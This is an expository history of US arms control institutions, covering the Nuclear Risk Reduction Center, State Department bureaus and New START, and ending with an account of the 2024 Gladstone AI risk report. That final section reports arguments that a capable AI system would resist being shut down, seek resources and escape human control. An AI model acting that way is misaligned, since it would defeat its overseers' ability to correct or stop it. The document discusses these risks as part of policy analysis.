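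The center also sends American notices to Russia. The responsible agency, often part of the Pentagon, drafts the notice and sends it to the center. Watch officers check the format and compare the text with the treaty, and other staff review it. The center then transmits the notice in English within the required period, and the Russians translate it themselves. This is much faster than the Circular 175 procedure because the United States made the political decision to share the information years earlier, when it accepted the treaty.

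The deadlines depend on how useful early notice is to the other side. The deadlines for launches and exercises come from two older agreements that New START incorporated. Russian Life (2009) describes the launch agreement, which Shultz and Shevardnadze signed in 1988. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) took effect in January 1990 and, like the agreement on the centers, has no end date.

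| Event | Deadline for notice | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile | At least 24 hours before, with the planned date, launch area and impact area | 1988 agreement |
| One major strategic exercise with heavy bombers each year | At least 14 days before | 1990 agreement |
| End of that exercise | Within 48 hours after | New START |
| New solid-fueled missile leaving its factory | At least 48 hours before | New START |
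| Change to the weapons database, except warhead numbers | Within 5 days after | New START |
| Full update of the database | Within 30 days after each six-month period | New START |

The center's work expanded beyond Moscow. In 1991 it became the American end of a network for the Organization for Security and Cooperation in Europe (OSCE), whose members exchange data on their armed forces. It began handling messages under the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and it has separate links with Ukraine and Kazakhstan. By 2023 it exchanged messages with more than 50 partners under 13 agreements. Its director at the time, Jody Daniel, gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov the counts used in the next table.

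| Agreement | Received 2019 | Sent 2019 | Received 2022 | Sent 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna Document (military activities in Europe) | 1,885 | 33 | 1,561 | 36 |
| New START | 854 | 1,514 | 891 | 1,182 |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 974 | 50 | 844 | 55 |
| Open Skies (observation flights; the US left in 2020) | 915 | 89 | none | none |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 70 | 101 | 77 | 122 |
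| Hague Code of Conduct (missile and space launches) | 13 | 31 | 66 | 114 |

The center exchanged 1,800 messages with Moscow in its first nine months, in 1988, nearly all of them under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It handled about 6,600 messages in 2019 and about 5,000 in 2022, including those sent under smaller agreements.

Message counts show that both governments followed the procedure thousands of times, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov concede that the counts do not show that the risk of war fell. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there are no failures to compare with the successes, and the effect of any message depends on who reads it and how they react.

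### Messages that no treaty required

On September 11, 2001, the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five levels of readiness. The attack on the Pentagon had cut the usual military line to Russia, so Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, had the center use the "good will" clause to tell the Russian Ministry of Defense that the alert "is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations". The message reached the ministry that would have been watching American forces, but whether it prevented anything is much less certain. Vladimir Putin was the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush after the attacks, so he was already inclined to help, and the two governments could also talk directly.

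Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast this with a 1995 launch from Norway. Norwegian scientists told the Russian Foreign Ministry in advance that they would fire a research rocket, but for reasons still unknown the notice never reached the crews of Russia's early warning system. President Boris Yeltsin and his military chiefs spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice through the Russian center would have reached the right people. That is plausible because the center is inside the Defense Ministry, but the Norwegian notice got lost within the Russian government, and a notice sent through the center could have too.

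In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the link for formal inquiries about cybersecurity incidents, so that neither side would mistake an accident or a criminal's work for an attack by the other. The center later added cyber notices to its OSCE work, and first used them in late 2020 to report on the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers planted malicious code in widely used network software. Governments seldom used the channel for cyber incidents. From 2017 to 2022 the center's cyber messages totaled 26 under the Russian and OSCE arrangements combined. The cyber arrangement depended on a government choosing to ask a question, which hackers working for a government have little reason to want answered, whereas missile factories and bomber bases produce events that must be reported every week.

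The best-known cyber message went out on October 31, 2016, when President Barack Obama's administration used the channel to tell Moscow to stop interfering in the US presidential election, then eight days away. The message followed a template that the two countries had designed for crises. A senior official told the columnist David Ignatius that "the fact that we used this channel was part of the messaging". Moscow confirmed receipt the next day but answered only after the election, with a denial, and stolen emails from the Democratic campaign kept appearing until the vote. The warning may have discouraged worse acts, such as tampering with voting systems, but there is no good way to tell.

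In the 2001 message, the United States explained one of its own actions to a government that did not want a clash. In 2016 the Obama administration demanded that Moscow stop something it was doing deliberately, and the center had nothing to offer in return.

### After New START

Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending New START and said it would not return until the United States stopped supporting Ukraine's defense. The United States voluntarily kept sending its notices until June 2023, hoping to draw Russia back. Officials told Time that year that Russian notifications would probably fall to less than 10 percent of their 2019 level. Russia also left the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 2023, and the United States then suspended its participation.

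The link between the two centers stayed open. Both governments promised to keep notifying each other of missile launches under the 1988 agreement, and operators kept testing the connection every two hours.

American satellites can still track much of what Russia does with its missiles, but they cannot count the warheads on them. Russia also no longer sends the half-yearly updates that reported its total of deployed warheads. Gottemoeller told Time that the United States does not rely on notifications alone to understand Russia's nuclear forces, but that "we have lost something there".

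The New START deadlines in the table above stopped being legally binding when the treaty expired in February 2026. Russia had proposed in September 2025 to keep the treaty's numerical limits, and Russian officials later complained that the Trump administration had shown little interest. The launch and exercise agreements are separate and did not expire with New START. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Russian officials have reaffirmed their commitment to launch notices and nuclear crisis communication.

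By May 2026 the United States had proposed that all five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty notify each other of launches and set up a way to communicate in a nuclear crisis, but the five had not agreed. On July 6 China tested a submarine-launched missile. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* records the State Department's complaint that China gave only a few hours' notice and too little detail. Russia must give the United States at least a day's notice of such a launch, but China has no similar agreement with Washington and has not joined the Hague Code, a voluntary arrangement with 145 participating countries. On November 19, 2026, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

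### The bill to write the center into law

The center operates under the 1987 agreement and presidential directives, and a president can rewrite the directives. On March 25, 2026, Representatives William Keating, a Democrat, and Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, introduced a bill to write the center into law. *H.R. 8086* (2026) would establish it within the State Department, have it report directly to the under secretary for arms control, and require it to exchange notifications around the clock. The center would also have to advise State's offices on the communication side of new agreements and help foreign governments run their own systems.

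The bill would prepare the center to exchange messages with China, which it does not yet do. The center would need at least one linguist on duty at all times who can translate both Mandarin and Russian and understands technical arms control matters. Few people have that combination of skills, and the center would need enough of them to cover every shift. In 2023 its staff were already experimenting with machine translation in case the center needed more languages than they could cover day and night. The bill as introduced authorizes no money for the extra linguists.

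The House referred the bill to its Foreign Affairs Committee. The American Institute of Physics page *William Keating* shows that the committee advanced two of Keating's other bills the next day, but not this one. The Congressional Research Service still described it as a proposal in late November 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Passing it would make the office harder for a president to close, but it could not make Russia or China send messages.

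### What has kept the center working

Agreed definitions leave the watch officers little to interpret. Under New START, a bomber counted as eliminated if its owner cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two, at a place that was obviously not an assembly joint, and left the pieces visible to satellites for 60 days. A prototype missile became a "new type" after its twentieth flight test or 30 days before deployment, unless its owner declared it one sooner. Negotiators needed long technical talks to settle such rules. Governments that want a center like this one for another subject, such as the AI incidents for which Washington and Beijing announced a channel in September 2026, would first need similar talks.

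Routine messages give the center regular practice. Gottemoeller and Zhukov note that these notices are in effect authorized in advance, so nobody has to ask a minister before sending one, and that a special message stands out and quickly gets officials' attention. They doubt that this will come easily to China, whose officials are not used to communicating without constant oversight. But China already exchanges launch notices with Russia, and in the 1990s it promised to exchange military data with Russia and three Central Asian states, so the practice is not entirely new to it. The larger weakness is that routine messages depend on treaties that require them. When New START stopped working, the center could keep the line open but had little left to send.

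Keeping the center out of crisis bargaining has protected it. Russia withheld its treaty data to put pressure on Washington over Ukraine, but had little to gain from also cutting a line that carried no negotiations. Using the link for demands, as Obama did in 2016, risks some of that protection, though Russia did not close the link in response.

The centers also need staff to answer messages, and both governments have kept people on duty since 1988, including during the war in Ukraine. The American officers are career diplomats and civil servants who work with communications specialists. They meet their foreign counterparts regularly to fix technical problems.

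The center has also survived because it limits no American weapons and the Pentagon helped to negotiate and run it. Its survival is therefore weak evidence of whether diplomats will press for restraint against the Pentagon's wishes. It has lasted through seven changes of president and through Donald Trump's first term, when he withdrew from the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the Open Skies Treaty. At the end of that term, his administration issued a memorandum that confirmed the center's role and gave it its broader name.

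## 1999–2021: arms control inside the State Department under presidents who disagreed about it

When ACDA closed in 1999, its director lost access to the president and its staff lost their own seat at meetings with other departments. Norman Wulf, who moved from ACDA to State in the merger, testified that an independent agency could speak for itself "at every step in the process", while an office inside State had to settle its disagreements with colleagues first (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *National Security Bureaucracy for Arms Control, Counterproliferation, and Nonproliferation*, 2009).

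Thomas Graham, a former acting director of ACDA, told the same hearing that State's regional offices usually won these arguments, for instance over whether to press Pakistan about its nuclear program or accuse Russia of breaking a treaty. Wulf cited as an example the Bush administration's agreement to cooperate on civilian nuclear power with India, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and was still building nuclear weapons.

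The law still let the under secretary advise the president separately, but Wulf said that this worked only "sort of" well at the end of the Clinton administration and not at all afterwards. An under secretary who used the power might have to contradict the secretary of state. Graham and Wulf, both ACDA veterans, wanted a separate agency back. Andrew Semmel, a Bush appointee at the hearing, was less sure, saying that no structure works if senior leaders don't want it to.

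### Bolton and two agreements, 2001

John Bolton became under secretary in 2001 with strong doubts about the value of treaties, many of which President George W. Bush shared. On December 13, 2001, Bush gave Russia notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, which he said hindered defenses against missiles from terrorists or "rogue" states (Bush (2001), in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*).

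Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld was the administration's most outspoken opponent of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Arms Control Association reported that observers considered Secretary of State Colin Powell the least supportive of withdrawal among Bush's top officials, though he defended the decision in public. Bolton, the State Department's chief arms control official, favored withdrawal and led talks with Russian officials about it, so his position was closer to Rumsfeld's than to Powell's.

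The second dispute concerned biological weapons. A 1972 convention bans them but has no system for checking compliance. Since 1995 governments had been negotiating a protocol to add one, with declarations of relevant laboratories and visits by inspectors. Donald Mahley, the State Department's negotiator, had led the delegation under Clinton and now led a review of American policy. That May The New York Times reported that officials from several agencies had found 38 problems with the draft and advised the White House to reject it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. BWC Protocol Policy Still Unclear With Talks Short on Time*.

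On July 25 Mahley told the negotiators in Geneva that the United States could not support the text "even with changes". He argued that visits would find almost nothing, because a government with a secret program would hide it in laboratories it did not have to declare. He also said inspections could expose American companies' trade secrets and research on defenses against biological attack. *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* cites an official in Geneva who said that no other country at the talks opposed the protocol. Most delegations were unwilling to go on without the United States.

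Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy on Clinton's National Security Council staff, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol. Ward (2004) argues in *The BWC Protocol* that the talks would have failed anyway, because any state could block agreement. Russia, which Western governments suspected of keeping an illegal program, wanted the protocol to specify quantities of germs that a country could hold without suspicion. Iran and others wanted to abolish the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.

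Ward is probably right that the talks were in trouble, but this does not explain why Washington refused to negotiate changes. He also notes that Clinton's officials doubted the protocol could reliably catch cheating. They supported it because more openness might still discourage some violations. The two administrations agreed on much of the technical problem but differed over whether the benefits of limited inspections justified opening American laboratories.

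Career officials had a part in this decision. Mahley had worked on the protocol under both presidents and the review drew on several agencies, so Bolton did not have to impose the criticisms on an unwilling staff. But ending the talks altogether was a political choice. As alternatives, Mahley mentioned tighter export controls, better responses to disease outbreaks and codes of ethics for scientists. Export controls work by denying others sensitive materials and technology, and none of these ideas would have opened American laboratories to foreign inspectors.

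### The 2005 merger

In 2004 State's inspector general found that the three bureaus formed from ACDA competed with each other. The nonproliferation staff had too much work, while some of the arms control staff were embarrassed at having too little. The inspectors recommended merging the nonproliferation and arms control bureaus and shrinking the verification bureau. Powell approved the merger that December. His successor, Condoleezza Rice, announced the new structure in July 2005, after Robert Joseph had replaced Bolton as under secretary. Some current and former officials considered a merger long overdue, according to the Arms Control Association's *State Department Reorganization Approved*.

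Dean Rust, a longtime nonproliferation official, thought the inspectors had mistaken a political fight for a structural problem. In the Arms Control Association's *Reorganization Run Amok*, he writes that Bolton distrusted the nonproliferation bureau because it sometimes disagreed with him, and encouraged the other two bureaus to intrude on its work. At a 2004 meeting on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five senior American officials gave statements, two of them embarrassingly repetitive.

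Joseph assigned the work of the merger to four political appointees, who worked with Bolton's former chief of staff. They met in near secrecy and chose the acting heads of the new offices before any career official joined them. They passed over the two bureaus' own civil servants for five of the twelve offices, including those that handled the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran and North Korea. Semmel, one of the four, later told senators that the panel had "dim knowledge" of the personnel system. Rust cites a Washington Post report in which an official involved said that leaders had reduced some career employees' influence because they considered those employees "disloyal".

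The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results. The figures below come from GAO's *State Department* (2009).

| | Before (2004) | After (2008) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff positions, arms control and nonproliferation | 314 | 291 |
| Staff positions, verification | 126 | 143 |
| Senior executives, all affected bureaus | 27 | 20 |
| All higher-ranking staff, including those executives | 91 | 100 |

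The inspectors had wanted a smaller verification bureau, but it grew. State officials told GAO that Congress had insisted on giving it more duties. Nine of the 14 people in the office that oversaw the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency left. A senior official considered it a success that the staff working on strategic arms talks with Russia had fallen from 22 people in three offices to four in one. State could not show that the merger had met its goals because it had never defined them clearly. The department accepted GAO's conclusions.

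The audit confirms the secrecy and the loss of experts. The evidence for a political purge is weaker, resting on Rust's account, the membership of the panel and an anonymous quotation. The effect on the offices' work is clearer. The new Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation gained offices for intercepting weapons shipments and for keeping weapons from terrorists, while the number of staff who could prepare another treaty with Moscow fell. Leadership also changed often, and Semmel served under five assistant secretaries, about one every 11 months, before he left in December 2007.

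### New START: the Pentagon's requirements come first

President Barack Obama took office wanting to replace the 1991 strategic arms treaty, START, which would expire in December 2009. Rose Gottemoeller led the negotiations as head of the verification bureau, which had taken over the remaining work on strategic treaties in 2005. In 2010 the administration renamed the bureau the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance (AVC) and gave it several offices from the nonproliferation bureau. Kimball notes that Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican who backed the new treaty, opposed putting arms control and verification in one bureau. Critics of that arrangement worry that officials who negotiate a treaty will be slow to find violations of it.

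Meanwhile, the Pentagon was conducting the Nuclear Posture Review, a study of what nuclear forces the country needed. Its analysts worked first on the questions the negotiators would face.

1. In the spring of 2009 they calculated how many warheads and launchers the military could give up and still deter an attack.
2. In July, Obama and President Dmitry Medvedev of Russia agreed on a range of 1,500 to 1,675 warheads and 500 to 1,100 launchers. The low end for launchers was Russia's preference.
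3. The American delegation took the military's other requirements to Geneva. The United States would keep land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, accept no meaningful limits on missile defense, and remain free to put conventional warheads on long-range missiles.
4. Officials representing the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs sat on the delegation. Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, helped to settle some of the last issues with his Russian counterpart.

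The final treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, counting each bomber as one warhead, and to 800 launchers, of which 700 could be deployed. It did not limit warheads in storage. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, Secretary of Defense Robert Gates and Mullen defended it together before the Senate. Obama also promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons laboratories and factories, much as President Clinton had promised the laboratories money in 1995. The Senate approved the treaty in December 2010 by 71 to 26.

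The treaty did restrain the United States. By March 2020 the country had cut 324 launchers and 427 deployed warheads from its 2011 totals, while Russia, which had started with fewer, had cut 111 and 211. These figures come from *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that favors arms control. The American cut in deployed warheads equaled only about 11 percent of the country's remaining stockpile, and some of the launchers were already out of use.

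This method was much more likely to produce a treaty than ACDA's fight for a test ban, because the Joint Chiefs had no reason to attack limits based on their own requirements. It also meant that State's negotiators started from a minimum the military had set. No public record shows the arms control bureau asking for limits lower than the Pentagon would accept, though the relevant files may still be classified.

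### Leaving treaties, 2017–2021

In 2014 the State Department publicly accused Russia of violating the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the INF Treaty. President Donald Trump's administration at first planned to stay in the treaty while pressing Russia to comply, but in October 2018 Trump announced that the United States would leave. Bolton, by then his national security adviser, had written an article against the treaty in 2011 with Paula DeSutter, who had run the verification bureau under Bush. According to press accounts at the time, some officials at State and the Pentagon wanted to delay the decision, but no published document shows what AVC's career staff advised.

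The treaty ended in August 2019. Supporters of withdrawal said the United States was the only side obeying it, and that China, which had never joined, had built hundreds of the missiles it banned. The Federation of American Scientists replied that leaving did nothing to bring Russia back into compliance and legally freed it to deploy more missiles. The United States tested a ground-launched missile 16 days after the treaty ended.

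In May 2020 the administration announced that it would also leave the Open Skies Treaty, which let members make unarmed observation flights over one another's territory. It complained that Russia had restricted flights over some areas. Two years earlier, Secretary of Defense James Mattis had written to a senator that staying in the treaty was in the national interest. His successor, Mark Esper, supported leaving.

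Officials also disagreed about New START. In 2018 the under secretary for arms control, Andrea Thompson, a Trump appointee, told senators that the United States benefited from the treaty's inspections and data exchanges. In 2020 Marshall Billingslea, the president's envoy for arms control, said that its verification system was "very weak" and that any further agreement would have to include China. China, which had about 320 warheads compared with about 3,800 in the American stockpile and 4,300 in the Russian one, refused to join. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs publicly supported the treaty. President Joe Biden extended it for five years in February 2021, two days before it would have expired.

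### The 2020 compliance report

AVC prepared an annual report on whether governments were keeping their arms control commitments. The 2020 edition concluded that the United States was in full compliance and that several other governments were not. Critics at the Federation of American Scientists saw it as a justification for leaving treaties. The report presented withdrawal from the INF Treaty as a "remedy" for Russia's breach, and it added a long section accusing Russia of failing to carry out promises from 1991 and 1992 about short-range nuclear weapons. Those promises were unilateral and did not provide for inspections.

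The sharpest disagreement was over nuclear testing. In its report, AVC judged other countries by the American zero-yield standard and concluded that Russia had conducted experiments that produced some nuclear yield. But it acknowledged that the United States did not know how many such experiments, "if any", Russia had conducted in 2019. On China, it concluded only that the United States could not rule out activity inconsistent with China's own testing moratorium. Any further evidence was in a classified annex, so outsiders could not check it, and Russia and China both denied the claims.

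The critics' complaint about the public evidence was fair, but they could not know what the annex contained. The report was also less one-sided than a pure argument for withdrawal, since it found Russia in compliance with New START and acknowledged the gaps in the testing claims. Career analysts may have insisted on those passages, but the published text does not identify who wrote what, and appointees who favored a harder line had to clear it.

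### Autonomous weapons at the UN

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by a person. The meetings take place under a 1980 convention that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, and decisions require consensus. The State Department led the American delegation, which included Pentagon lawyers and policy officials. The delegation opposed a ban, and in 2018 it considered even a non-binding political document premature.

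The delegation gave several reasons. The law of war already forbids attacks with any weapon that are indiscriminate or would cause excessive civilian harm. Governments had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was, and a loose definition could cover defenses that had protected ships from missiles for decades. The delegation also argued that autonomy could save civilians. In a 2018 paper, the United States gave examples such as munitions that disable themselves if they miss their target and systems that help commanders notice civilians.

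The United States wanted governments to share good practices for reviewing new weapons, testing them and training their operators, instead of adopting a ban. Its model was a 2012 Pentagon directive, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2019 the governments in Geneva agreed on 11 non-binding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions on using these weapons.

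The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of advocacy groups, wanted a binding treaty, and by 2020 about 30 governments had called for a ban. Supporters of a ban argued that the law of war requires human judgments that software cannot make, such as whether a military gain justifies the expected civilian deaths. If a machine killed civilians unlawfully, it might also be unclear whom to punish. Best practices would not be binding, and no one would check whether armies followed them.

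The critics were persuasive about some of the American examples, such as bombs that can disable themselves. A ban on machines selecting human targets would still allow these, because a bomb can disable itself without choosing whom to attack. The Americans had the stronger case on definitions, because existing defenses already select and engage incoming missiles by themselves. Much of the remaining dispute was over when a person must exercise judgment. The United States thought a commander could do so when deciding where and how to use a system, while many of its critics wanted a person to control each attack.

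### Judging 1999–2021 by the three tests

The offices pressed for a limit on American forces in New START. They did not press for limits on missile defense or autonomous weapons, and State's negotiator announced the American rejection of inspections for biological laboratories. Much of the difference depended on which officials were in charge. The experienced staff who remained after 2005 had been unable to stop Bolton's allies from reorganizing the offices, but they helped negotiate a treaty once a president wanted one.

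No known case from these years shows the arms control offices winning a limit over the Pentagon's objection. In the clearest public disagreements, two Pentagon leaders, Mattis and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, each defended a treaty that other Trump administration officials wanted to abandon or let lapse. Supporters of a limit on military technology in those years might have found allies among officers who valued the information a treaty gave them.

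New START narrowly survived a change of president. Thompson defended it under Trump, but it was a few weeks from expiry when Biden took office. The offices opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons more consistently. The American delegation opposed one under Obama, Trump and Biden, and in December 2021 it proposed a non-binding code of conduct instead.

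## 2022–2024: the AI risk studies the State Department paid for

In October 2022, ISN, the State Department's nonproliferation bureau, advertised for a study of the dangers of advanced AI. A small company called Gladstone AI delivered the finished report in February 2024. It proposed that Congress outlaw the training of AI models above a certain size, which would have affected American companies first. ISN paid for the report, but no public record shows that it supported the proposal.

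### Why a nonproliferation office asked about AI

Gladstone's founders included two brothers, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who had already run an AI company together. The release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020 convinced them that AI would improve quickly as companies built larger models, and in 2021 they began briefing American officials. Many agreed that the risks were significant but said that another team was responsible for them, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. In late 2021 the brothers found ISN, whose staff already worked with other departments on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. ISN wanted a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitored.

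HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists the State Department's notice as *Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research and Development (R&D) Safety and Security* (2022). The department offered one award of up to $250,000 from its Nonproliferation and Disarmament Fund, which usually pays for work such as removing or destroying weapons materials abroad. The listing does not name Gladstone, but the date, sum and subject match the contract that TIME found in public records. Applications closed on November 28, 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so ISN was not reacting to the excitement that followed.

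AI resembles ISN's usual subjects in some ways. A few companies make the advanced chips that AI needs, much as a limited number of suppliers make parts for uranium centrifuges, and a government or criminal group could steal a trained model and use it in an attack. beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* quotes Gladstone describing its task as assessing the "proliferation and security risk from weaponized and misaligned AI". A misaligned system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Nonproliferation officials normally ask who else might get a dangerous technology, but a misaligned system could be dangerous even if it never left the American company that built it.

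### How Gladstone did the study

The Harrises wrote the report with Mark Beall, who told VentureBeat that he had previously headed AI policy at the Defense Department (*Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety*). They worked on it for thirteen months and spoke with more than 200 people, including American, British and Canadian officials, staff at the leading AI companies, and people from cloud computing companies and safety organizations (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024, in *Defense in Depth*).

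Jeremie Harris said in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* that Gladstone interviewed executives, safety researchers, engineers working on new capabilities, and skeptics of AI risk. It also held workshops where government specialists in weapons of mass destruction tried to find faults in the analysis and recommendations. Gladstone delivered the 247-page report to the State Department on February 26, 2024, and published it on March 11. According to its first page, the views are the authors' own and do not reflect those of the department or the US government.

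### Weaponization and loss of control

The report covers two kinds of catastrophe. The first, which the authors call weaponization, is the use of AI to cause mass harm, for example by designing a biological weapon or directing a swarm of drones. Egan's CNN article *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* describes a hypothetical case from a related Gladstone document, in which someone types a one-line order for an untraceable attack on the North American electric grid and gets a plan that works. The authors also feared that a foreign government could steal a model from a poorly protected American company.

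The second risk is loss of control, in which an AI system becomes so capable that people cannot contain it. The study connects this risk to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that outperforms people in all economic and strategic fields.

1. A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being turned off, because it cannot reach the goal once someone has turned it off.
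2. For similar reasons it will tend to gain resources and keep its options open. The authors cite a 2019 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved mathematically that in many simplified environments most goals favor such behavior.
3. Developers cannot yet reliably give a very capable system the goals they intend.

The authors acknowledge that there is "no direct empirical evidence" that a future AGI would behave dangerously, and none that it would behave safely. They rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, and they say this method has significant limitations. They think competition makes both dangers worse, because the first company to build AGI might take most of the profits, and safety work that brings in no money slows a company down.

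### The five lines of effort

| Line of effort | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Interim safeguards, within one to three years | An "AI Observatory" to track the field; temporary safety rules for developers; a task force from several agencies to oversee them; controls on chips and other supplies |
| Preparedness | Training for officials; a list of warning signs for AI incidents; contingency plans |
| Research | Public money for AI safety research; safety and security standards |
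| Permanent law, after four years or more | A new agency to license advanced AI; civil and criminal liability for harm |
| International rules | Safeguards in international law; an International AI Agency to check compliance; joint supply controls with allies |

The plan puts domestic law before international law, so the United States would limit its own companies before other countries had agreed to anything. Under the fifth line, an international agency would check every member, while supply controls would keep chips from countries outside the group. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy and shares many of the authors' fears, summed up the supply controls as "AI for me (and my friends) but not for thee" (Mowshowitz (2024), in *On the Gladstone Report*). He could not find an explanation of why China would sign.

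### Breakout time and limits on computing power

In nonproliferation, "breakout time" is how long a country would need to make enough material for one nuclear bomb. Harris and colleagues use the term for the time someone would need to train an AI system from scratch that equals the current best. Government planners would decide how much warning they need, and regulators would set limits to match. In the report's example, the goal is that training a model equal to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced, would take 18 months under worst-case assumptions.

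A simplified calculation shows how breakout time depends on chips. An outside estimate puts GPT-4's training at about 2.1×10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Finishing in 18 months, or about 47 million seconds, would require about 4.4×10¹⁷ operations per second, which is roughly the output of 1,350 Nvidia H100 chips running at a third of their rated speed. Twice as many chips would halve the time, as would an algorithm that needed half as many operations. Regulators who want to lengthen breakout time therefore have to limit access to chips, and perhaps also the spread of better algorithms.

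The report gives an example of a licensing system based on the number of operations used in training. The figures below come from Mowshowitz's reading of the full report.

| Tier | Operations used in training | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 10²³ | Largely free of restrictions |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Developers must check the model's score on a standard test |
| 3 | 10²⁴ to 10²⁵, or a score of 70 percent on that test | Developers need permission and must protect the model from theft |
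| 4 | Above 10²⁵ | Too dangerous to develop for now |

The test is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects. It would identify a model that did well despite using little computing power.

Accounts differ on whether the example would have banned GPT-4. TIME reported that the agency could set the ban just above the computing power used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, but if the outside estimate is right, GPT-4 used about twice the Tier 4 minimum. OpenAI has not published the actual figure. Either way, the example was much stricter than existing policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, ten times the Tier 4 minimum, but did not ban them.

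### Limits on publishing models and research

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run the model and change it. The authors urged the government to quickly consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for violators. Users can cheaply remove a published model's safeguards, and nobody can take the weights back. Edouard Harris told TIME that open-source software was "overall massively positive for the world" and that he and his coauthors had spent a long time looking for alternatives to the restriction.

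They also suggested that a new agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes training more efficient, though they conceded that this might be unworkable and hurt American companies. Chip exporters might need to include technology that lets the government see whether buyers are using the chips for large training runs. In an emergency, the agency could suspend licenses or halt AI work altogether, and companies could sue for their losses if the order was unjustified.

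### Objections and the authors' replies

Critics had good reason to question the interview evidence. Interviewers asked staff at leading AI companies how likely it was that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, and the answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. Edouard Harris later said that only "5-10" people had answered (Krietzberg 2024, *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*). The report itself described the estimates as informal and probably biased. Mowshowitz thought the question was vague because an election influenced by AI might count. No such incident is known from 2024, but this doesn't disprove the estimates, since even the highest left an 80 percent chance that none would happen.

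Mowshowitz also pointed out that the report quoted only three people out of about 200 to support its claim that companies were unprepared for loss of control, and he asked what share of the others agreed. The Harrises told The Washington Times (2024) that they would not link particular problems to particular companies because they had to protect their sources. That is a fair reason to withhold names, since employees could lose their jobs, but the report could have given percentages without identifying anyone, so that readers could judge whether the quotations were typical.

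Critics also called the remedies too severe. Mowshowitz wanted the ban to start no lower than 10²⁷ operations, because the report's example threshold would have outlawed models that companies were already selling. Edouard Harris replied that all the numbers illustrated a method and that the report said so in several places. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but expected readers to treat the numbers as a proposal anyway. He was probably right, because people remember a specific number more easily than the caveat that comes with it.

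Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to ban large training runs without some outside shock. He also doubted that an American ban on publishing weights would work, since developers could move to Europe. The plan partly addressed this problem by calling for a treaty to extend the rules to other countries, but that was its last and hardest stage. It also acknowledged that better algorithms could eventually make any limit on computing power impractical.

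Other critics questioned the authors' motives. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* linked the report to effective altruism, a movement in which some people work on preventing human extinction. The article mentioned that Edouard Harris had posted for years on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI, though Harris denied being an effective altruist. Mowshowitz says the movement did not fund Gladstone. The company's connection with political advocacy is better documented. Beall left to start Americans for AI Safety, which planned to raise millions of dollars to make AI an issue in the 2024 elections. The group launched the day the report came out. Gladstone also made its money by briefing officials, and its plan recommended much more training for them. These interests justify checking the report's claims carefully, but they do not show that the claims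 are false.

David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that the report contained "a lot of hype" but also real threats. He doubted that AGI was near but supported stronger security at AI companies, which would protect against theft whether or not AGI arrived.

### What followed inside the government

No public document shows that ISN decided to add AI to its list. A State Department official confirmed to Egan that the department had commissioned the report but said it did not represent the government's views. The department did not answer TIME's question about what ISN had decided. A White House spokesperson responded by praising Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Congress has not created the licensing agency.

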